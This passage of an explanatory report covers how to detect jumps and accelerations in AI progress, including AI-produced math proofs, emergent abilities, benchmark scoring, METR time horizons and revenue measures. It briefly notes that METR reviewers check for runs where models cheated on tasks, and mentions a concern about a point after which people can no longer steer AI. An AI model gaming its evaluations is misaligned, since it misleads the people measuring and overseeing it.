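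Publication dates also exaggerate the steps. The Unique Games paper is dated 23 September, but OpenAI released it two weeks later with hundreds of others. Three computer scientists also hurried to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

Some yes-or-no problems also have a measure of partial progress. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that at least a third of them do, and by 2020 other mathematicians had raised the proven share to 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude raised it to 67.2% in August 2026. That is more than 100 years ahead of the trend since 1974.

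In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zeros lie beyond a certain distance from the line. Earlier mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver. Experts have since worked through that proof (Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026)). The final proof in November followed two large partial advances, and someone tracking them would have been less surprised by it. Tracking partial advances fails for unit distances because the best arrangement had hardly improved since 1946, so the earlier rate of progress was about zero.

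The two descriptions are compatible. Settling 90 of 500 problems in a year corresponds to an annual hazard of about 20%, or 29 times the old rate. If the hazard had climbed smoothly to that level from July 2025 to October 2026, it would have doubled about every three months. That growth would appear as a steep but steady curve on a graph with monthly points, and as a jump on one with yearly points.

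More attempts may also explain part of the rise. Leech and colleagues estimate that a result in the October release took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's premium service, although the result on the Riemann zeros took more. When results take so little computing, a company can try thousands of problems, including ones no human had time for. An analyst should therefore report the success rate per attempt, about 9% here, alongside the number of resolutions per year.

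### Achievements with no track record

For conjectures, the analyst can use past waiting times, but some achievements have neither a trend nor similar achievements to compare them with. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) presents a method for these cases. It estimates when AGI might arrive, using little more than the fact that researchers had tried since 1956 without success.

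The simplest tool for this is Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1 ÷ (n + 2). By 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance for the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected the rule because it also implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% within ten.

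His alternative begins with a more sensible chance of success in the first year, 1/N, and lowers it with each failure. In the version he prefers:

chance in the next year = 1 ÷ (N + n)

chance in the next k years = k ÷ (N + n + k − 1)

With N = 300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%.

The analyst gets N from a *reference class*, a group of past achievements that seem similar. Davidson used four:

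| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 (lower bound), 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | 0.5%, 4% or 12% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Below 9% or 4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
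| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6% |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years. Davidson considered its data the best of the four but its relevance the lowest, because resolving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

The choice of reference class can determine nearly all of the forecast. If N is 300, for example, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson largely accepts that his answer depends on this choice. He chose these four classes because he could get usable numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant, and he thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

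One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the method, called the method useless because a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same estimate should apply to anything else in the same classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson had a similar worry and tried to address it with his second class. If the method predicts that a dozen transformative technologies will arrive within a decade, its starting probabilities are too high.

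The method is most useful for showing which assumption a forecast depends on. It is less useful as a forecast because, by design, it leaves out evidence about how close researchers are. For the Riemann hypothesis, with N = 170 and 166 years of failure, it gives a chance of 1 in 336 for 2026, while the exponential curve gives about 1 in 170. Neither estimate uses the partial results from August and October.

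Davidson's answer also depends on what counts as a trial. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' working years, and 15% when he counted the computing power used to develop AI. The same choice arises in mathematics. If each calendar year is a trial, 2026 added one for the Riemann hypothesis, just as 1926 did, but if each attempt is a trial, 2026 may have added more than many earlier decades combined.

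## Score AI systems without creating or hiding a jump

Many tests of AI systems mark each answer either right or wrong, which can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Giving credit for partly correct answers can instead hide a real jump. Researchers have argued about this since 2022, mostly in the context of language models, which are AI systems that learn by predicting text.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

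Wei, Tay and colleagues (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They called an ability *emergent* if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They measured size by the amount of computing used in training or by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

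For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters scored no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion scored far better. Wei and colleagues also manually sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests. Their full list has 137 emergent abilities, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

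These graphs plot scores against size instead of time, so they don't directly show a discontinuity in years. Google's largest PaLM model took about eight times as much computing to train as the largest GPT-3. If developers quadrupled their computing every year (an invented figure), an eightfold increase would take a year and a half.

The models are also far apart in size. The Chinchilla family, for example, goes from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion with no models in between, so a gradual improvement can look like a jump.

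### How all-or-nothing marking makes a cliff

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the marking had produced many of these leaps. Suppose a task has L steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

chance of completing the whole task = p^L

| Success at each step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
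|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

Scoring a model only on tasks where every step must succeed can create a discontinuity even when the model improves steadily at each step. If its error rate at each step halves every year, from 20% to 10% to 5%, its score on 50-step tasks rises from 0.001% to 0.5% to 8%. On a linear trend, the third score is 13 years ahead, which would count as a substantial discontinuity. On an exponential trend, it is about half a year behind. If the steps are independent, an analyst can recover the success rate at each step by taking the 50th root of the score.

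Real scores can behave similarly. Berti and colleagues cite models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters that got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. Each doubling in size added about 6 percentage points between the first two models and 19 points between the last two, so progress seems to speed up. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the success rates per digit are about 22%, 43% and 93%. On that measure, each doubling added about 19 points at first and 13 later, so the acceleration disappears.

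Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked whole answers right or wrong, performance on the longer answers rose abruptly. They then marked the same answers by how many changes they needed to be correct, and the improvement looked smooth.

They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. This is easy to miss with a small test. For example, a model that solves 0.5% of problems has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

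Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-Bench results for models they couldn't run themselves. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible leaps. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei's team had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics. One requires the exact answer, and the other checks whether the model gave its highest probability to the right option. That share is less striking if most BIG-Bench tests use those two metrics. For Google's LaMDA models, the leaps disappeared when Schaeffer's team switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

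The researchers could also create apparent leaps on purpose. A family of image models got steadily better at reproducing pictures, but when they counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that checking many metrics produces false alarms. They estimate that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations.

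### When the steps are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not hold for real models. It can fail in several ways, which affect the result differently.

The formula can underestimate success on long tasks when some problems are harder than others. If a model makes no errors on half of the problems and gets 90% of steps right on the other half, its average success per step is 95%. The formula then predicts that it will complete 8% of 50-step tasks, but it will complete about 50%.

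A model may also learn to check its work. Suppose it gets 90% of steps right at first, then starts catching and fixing four fifths of its errors. Its success per step rises to 98%, and its all-or-nothing score on 50-step tasks rises from 0.5% to 36%. This is a real change in what the model can do, and all-or-nothing marking makes it easy to see.

A graded score can hide a jump when a single step is the obstacle. If a model can do the first 49 steps of a 50-step task but never the last one, it gets a graded score of 98%. When a later model masters the last step, the graded score rises by only 2 points, while the share of completed tasks rises from 0% to 100%.

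### Leaps that survive graded marking

Berti and colleagues criticize the choice of graded metric, which counts the corrections an answer needs. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one correction is needed to reach the right answer, 9724, although the model is wrong by 7,000. They also think Schaeffer's cut-off for calling a result emergent was too strict. It required the total rise in score to be at least 100 times the typical step between neighbouring models, and they suggest that 20 might be enough. But their own example of a suspicious leap, with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, rises by only 8.5 times the typical step, so it would also fall short of a cut-off of 20.

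Wei and colleagues had already tried partial credit on three tasks and still found leaps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of their metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, compare strings of words with a reference answer. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that both can change sharply when the underlying error rate changes only slightly.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. The team trained more than 30 models and compared the models' test scores with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and a test of school mathematics, models scored at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam,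 Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they measured the probability that models gave to the right answer.

After the threshold, though, scores climbed gradually, so for discontinuity analysis this is a change in the trend's slope rather than a jump. The change still matters, because anyone extrapolating from models above the threshold would have predicted no progress.

### Luck in training

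Models of the same size can also turn out differently because training starts from random numbers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

As the models got bigger, the most common score jumped. But the share of successful models rose gradually, and so did their average score, apart from one abrupt change when the models went from two layers to three. The models still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so right-or-wrong scoring had not created the groups.

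Suppose 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of training runs succeed at four increasingly large model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size might well see two failures followed by two successes, and report a sudden new ability.

Training large models hundreds of times was impractical, so Zhao and colleagues randomized the last part of an existing model and trained it further, repeating this 80 times. When a tenth of the training data came from MMLU, the half-billion-parameter versions again split into two groups. One group scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because its models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. The 1.5-billion-parameter versions all scored about 25% or higher. Part of the apparent jump on MMLU may therefore be a jump in how well models follow the format.

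Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps during training. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size. In one task, the model had to recognize a repeating sequence and continue it. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. All ten runs learned the task at each of the two largest sizes, but some runs with smaller models never did.

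Although probability is a graded measure, it can exaggerate a leap because a steady fall in a model's loss on an answer makes the probability rise faster and faster. A second experiment by Baherwani and colleagues is therefore more convincing. They took the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it uses, from just after the leap and put them into the copy saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so something specific inside the model had changed. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and the main tests each used a single example.

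Two other studies from 2025, which Berti and colleagues summarize, seem to disagree. Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web pages and invented biographies. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies, the models memorized almost nothing from the biographies. These thresholds persisted in a continuous measure of error. Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. Both results can be right, because models from different developers may cross a threshold at different sizes, and pooling them would blur the threshold.

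A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported leaps but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for this, since they never claimed that models cannot have emergent abilities.

### When only a complete answer counts

A graded score may be smooth and still measure the wrong thing. A program that crashes on its last line may be worthless to someone who can't repair it, and a proof with one false step doesn't prove the theorem. Wei and colleagues point out that an exact match is the only sensible test for unscrambling the letters of a word. Similarly, doctors count cures, and an aeroplane has to cross the whole ocean to hold the transatlantic speed record.

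The right metric depends on what people would do with an incomplete answer. If a programmer can find and fix the one faulty step in a few minutes, 49 correct steps out of 50 are worth nearly as much as 50. If finding the fault takes as long as doing the work from scratch, the 49 correct steps are worth almost nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no studies on whether people's judgements have such thresholds.

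A leap in completed tasks can therefore be a real leap in usefulness, even if each step improved smoothly. The graded score is still valuable because people can use it to anticipate such a leap. In the invented example above, someone tracking errors per step could have predicted the rise from 0.5% to 8%, and then to 28% a year later.

### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A test that is too hard for every current model gives scores at the floor (zero or the level of guessing) and hides any progress below it. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the probabilities smaller models gave to correct answers were already improving while their ordinary scores stayed near chance.

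Scores that stay at chance as models grow have misled experts. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that its design might be to blame and proposed training a different kind of model. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without such a redesign.

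Benchmarks also have a ceiling. Once models get nearly everything right, a much better model can gain only a few points. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by early 2025, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them very well.

The range of question difficulty also affects how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model's ability starts at 0 and rises by 10 points a year, and the model can answer any question whose difficulty is below its ability. If a test's questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the score takes ten years to go from zero to 100%. If they all lie between 50 and 55, the score stays at zero for five years and then reaches 100% within six months. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an average over easy and hard questions can seem to have a threshold even when progress within each group is smoother.

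### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions because models had reached the ceiling on older tests. The best model scored 8% in early 2025. All reported scores were still below 30% when *Why Language Models Hallucinate* came out in September 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools.

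This is strong evidence that AI systems have become much better at hard questions with short, known answers. Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on such questions. Such a score doesn't measure whether a system can choose a research problem or work on one that has no known answer.

The rise is also poor evidence of a discontinuity. Scores started low partly because the organizers tried each question on leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right half the time. The questions it happened to miss would go into the test, and on a second attempt it might get half of those right without having improved.

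Given the dates, progress seems fairly steady. The best score rose by less than 22 points in the eight months to September 2025, or under 2.8 points a month. It rose by more than 44 points in the next 14 months, or over 3.1 points a month. Tool use may account for some of the later gain.

The test leaves too little room for a substantial discontinuity, as did the raw error rate in AlexNet's contest. If the best score in September 2025 was 20%, it had been rising by 18 points a year, so even a jump to 100% would have equaled less than five years of progress at that rate.

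The real ceiling is probably below 100%, because some official answers are wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked every question, accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer had been wrong.

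If the whole gain came from those faulty questions, they made up roughly 18 to 33% of the questions compared. A perfect model would lose marks on many of them, so a score of 74% on the original version could be close to the ceiling. An analyst who saw scores level off near that score might wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

### A procedure for scoring

1. Decide what a partly correct answer is worth before testing any models. Ask the people who would use the answers, and write down whether the main metric will be graded or all-or-nothing.
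2. Report both scores for the same set of answers. For a multi-step task, also report which steps fail, since an average can conceal a single obstacle.
3. Test several model sizes, close enough together to show the shape of the curve. If possible, include several training runs of each size and copies saved during training. For a large model that developers can afford to train only once, say that luck may have affected the result.
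4. Include easier and harder questions, and report each group separately. The easiest should be within reach of the weakest model, and the hardest should be beyond the strongest. Check the official answers, especially where strong models agree with each other and disagree with the answer key.
5. Use enough questions to detect a low score. A model that gets 1% right has a 37% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, but only a 5% chance on 300.
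6. Put the results in order of release date before calculating a jump in years, and keep conditions such as the use of tools the same throughout.

The two scores can then be read together:

| Graded score | All-or-nothing score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | Leaps | Small improvements have added up to complete answers, so usefulness may have jumped although the underlying skill did not |
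| Leaps | Leaps | The skill itself may have jumped, or the model may have learned the answer format; more training runs would help to rule out luck |
| Already high, barely moves | Leaps | The model has overcome one last obstacle |
| Rises steadily | Stays near zero | The models are improving, but complete answers are still out of reach |
| Stays at the floor | Stays at the floor | The test is too hard to show whether the models are improving |

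## Choose a measure of overall AI progress

Tests such as MMLU become too easy within a few years, so tracking how fast AI is improving overall requires a measure that lasts longer. The table sorts the four main kinds of measure into the types that AI Impacts used for its trends.

| Measure | What it stands for | Type | Start of the record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | How well a model predicts text | Feature | 2022, in OpenAI's published series | Misses whatever developers add after the model has learned to predict text |
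| Length of task completed | How big a job a model can do by itself | Performance proxy | 2019 | Few very long tasks with known human times |
| Composite benchmark index | General performance across many tests | Performance proxy | 2022 | Depends on which tests exist |
| Effects on research or the economy | What AI is worth to the people who use it | Value proxy | A few years for AI revenue, centuries for world output | Comes late and has many other causes |

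### Prediction loss

Developers first pretrain a language model by teaching it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding the model for doing well at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Pretraining loss describes the model before any RL.

To calculate it, the developer shows the model text it has never seen and records the probability, p, that it gave to each piece that really came next:

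loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the right piece a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, the same as for someone guessing between two equally likely options. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He thinks a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict text, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. He also released OpenAI's figures, measured on a fixed sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

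Loss has stayed informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. But it can miss most of the progress in a period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models still improved a great deal, mostly through RL and other work after pretraining. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica gives them capability scores of 127 and 149.

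Comparisons can also go wrong because models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 pieces with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 90. Another divides it into 80 longer pieces and predicts the passage equally well. Its average loss is 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.13, so it looks worse. OpenAI changed how its models divide text with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, they hide some of the progress after GPT-4.

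An analyst also cannot tell from the loss which abilities a model will have. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees drawbacks in using it to limit how fast AI advances. If developers agreed to a limit on loss, they would have a reason to get more out of RL instead.

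### Length of task completed

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the metric, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the calculation works:

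1. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times.
2. Each model attempts each task six times. The tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
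3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can also be written in terms of odds, where k is a number that determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer:

odds of success = (time horizon ÷ task length)^k

Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours and k is 1. Its odds of success are 2 to 1 (67%) on a one-hour task and 1 to 2 (33%) on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is half an hour, because an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1.

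A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. A model's success rate can also vary widely among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

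From 2019 to early 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, possibly faster towards the end. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months.

The metric becomes very imprecise when models can do nearly all the tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier, had a time horizon of about 5 hours. If time horizons double every seven months, an increase from 5 to 12 hours equals almost nine months of progress, which puts the new model about six months ahead of trend. The confidence interval extends from two months behind trend to two years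 ahead.

METR has warned since May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours from that set of tasks are unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add, since one human attempt at a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America.

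ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how quickly they double, but an error that grew with the length of the task would. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

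Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get harder for AI systems unevenly as they get longer. Difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A slightly more capable model could have a much longer time horizon, producing a discontinuity in the metric without much change in ability.

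A correct answer on these tasks can also be less useful than it looks. METR's *Notes* describe a study of another benchmark, in which AI systems fix bugs in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests.

### A composite index

No single test can track AI progress from GPT-3.5 to the models of late 2026, because either the early models would score near the minimum or the later ones would score near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests using item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare candidates who had answered different questions.

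Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematical ability:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of a that best match all the results. The ECI works in much the same way, but uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

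Suppose a model scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, and a is 1 for both. The formula puts the model's ability 2.2 units above the easy test and 2.2 below the hard one, so the tests are 4.4 units apart. A later model scores 73% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit above that test and 3.2 units ahead of the earlier model. This comparison doesn't require giving the later model the easy test, on which it should score over 99%.

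Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, but they don't affect the size of a jump measured in years, because doubling the width of the scale would double both the jump and the earlier yearly rate.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 158.55 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, or about 15 points a year. The lower bound of GPT-5.4 Pro's confidence interval is 156.1, about two months of progress below the estimate, so the index separates recent models better than the time horizon does. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked highest.

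The estimate looks more precise than it is, because the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the benchmarks are the wrong ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Benchmarks tend to cover tasks that a computer can mark, and RL works best on the same kind of task. The ECI and the time horizon could therefore both speed up while progress elsewhere did not, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

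### Revenue and world output

Measures of economic value avoid this problem because they count what people will pay for. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold per year in 2026.

Combined revenue growth can accelerate like this even if neither company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

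World output is the broadest of these metrics, and Christiano used it in his 2018 essay to define gradual progress. Progress is gradual by his definition if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output normally grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years.

The test is about the order of events, and AI Impacts' thresholds would give a different kind of answer. A doubling in one year equals about 23 years of normal growth, which is a jump of 22 years. Growth of 19% in one year equals about six years of normal growth, so someone checking one year at a time would find a series of five-year jumps and no substantial discontinuity.

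Steady growth in AI can pass or fail the test, depending on its speed. In this invented example, AI contributes $0.1 trillion to a world economy of about $110 trillion, and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year.

| Year | World growth if AI's contribution triples every year | World growth if it grows eightfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% |
| 4 | 7% | 211% |
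| 5 | 15% | |
| 6 | 35% | |
| 7 | 73% | |
| 8 | 125% | |

World output narrowly passes Christiano's test with tripling but fails it with eightfold growth, even though AI's contribution still follows a smooth exponential curve. In both cases, world output looks almost normal at first because AI is such a small part of it.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo objected to using output at all. He cares most about the point after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out, and he argues that it could come before output accelerates. A company might use its best systems to build better ones before selling them. Factories, hospitals and building sites take years to adopt a new technology, and laws may slow them further. If that point does come before output accelerates, an analyst watching output would notice it too late.

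Someone on Christiano's side can reply that slightly weaker systems would come before the decisive ones. These would already be very valuable, and companies would sell them to pay for the chips and electricity that the next ones need. Todd makes a similar point about revenue paying for computing power. This is a good reason to expect large AI revenues before any decisive event, but less reason to expect world output to have doubled by then, since AI companies could raise enormous sums while making up a few per cent of the economy.

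Another reply is that Christiano offered his test to settle what "gradual" means, which it can do without giving early warning. That seems right, but Kokotajlo's practical point still holds, because nobody can apply the test in full until world output has doubled within one year, or at least within four. An analyst who wants a warning should use revenue, investment or the speed of AI research as the main metric, and keep world output for judging the transition afterwards.

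### A jump in level or a faster pace

Several organisations reported in 2026 on whether AI progress had accelerated, and their answers ranged from no change to a sevenfold increase. To compare them, the analyst first has to separate a jump in level, after which progress continues at its old pace, from a lasting change of pace. If progress becomes k times as fast, then after t years:

years ahead of the old trend = (k − 1) × t

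If the pace of AI progress doubled, a metric would take ten years to get ten years ahead of its previous trend, so yearly checks would never show a substantial discontinuity. Because such a change would still matter a great deal, it is better to report it separately.

Epoch AI found both kinds of change in an April 2026 analysis. It fitted eight curves to the ECI, METR's time horizon, its own mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It then compared how well the curves predicted later results. For the first three metrics, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Recent RL may have helped less there because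 WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may make an acceleration harder to detect.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found a much larger change in OpenAI's loss figures. Across the published models, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate equals more than five years at the old one, so by November 2026 the models were about four and a half years ahead of the old trend. If the new pace lasted, they would be ten years ahead by autumn 2027.

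The factor of seven is large partly because the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, it fell by 0.08 in a year or less, and the recent pace is at most twice that rate. At the earlier rate, models would have reached 0.76 by about the beginning of 2025, so the 2026 models look late. This earlier baseline rests on only two models, but the sevenfold change depends too much on the choice of baseline to be a robust finding about the technology.

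The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the delay arose because OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. The loss should then fall more slowly again once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a lasting acceleration would continue. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

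METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a different metric, an internal version of the ECI called AECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

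Another forum user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and thinks it fits a jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this version combines a jump with a faster pace. With so few models on the graph, it is hard to tell the two apart.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate.

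| Result | Metric | Models | Period | Who had access | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, April | ECI, time horizon and mathematics index | Public models from many companies | From 2023, with the change in 2024 | Anyone | Jump, then two to three times as fast |
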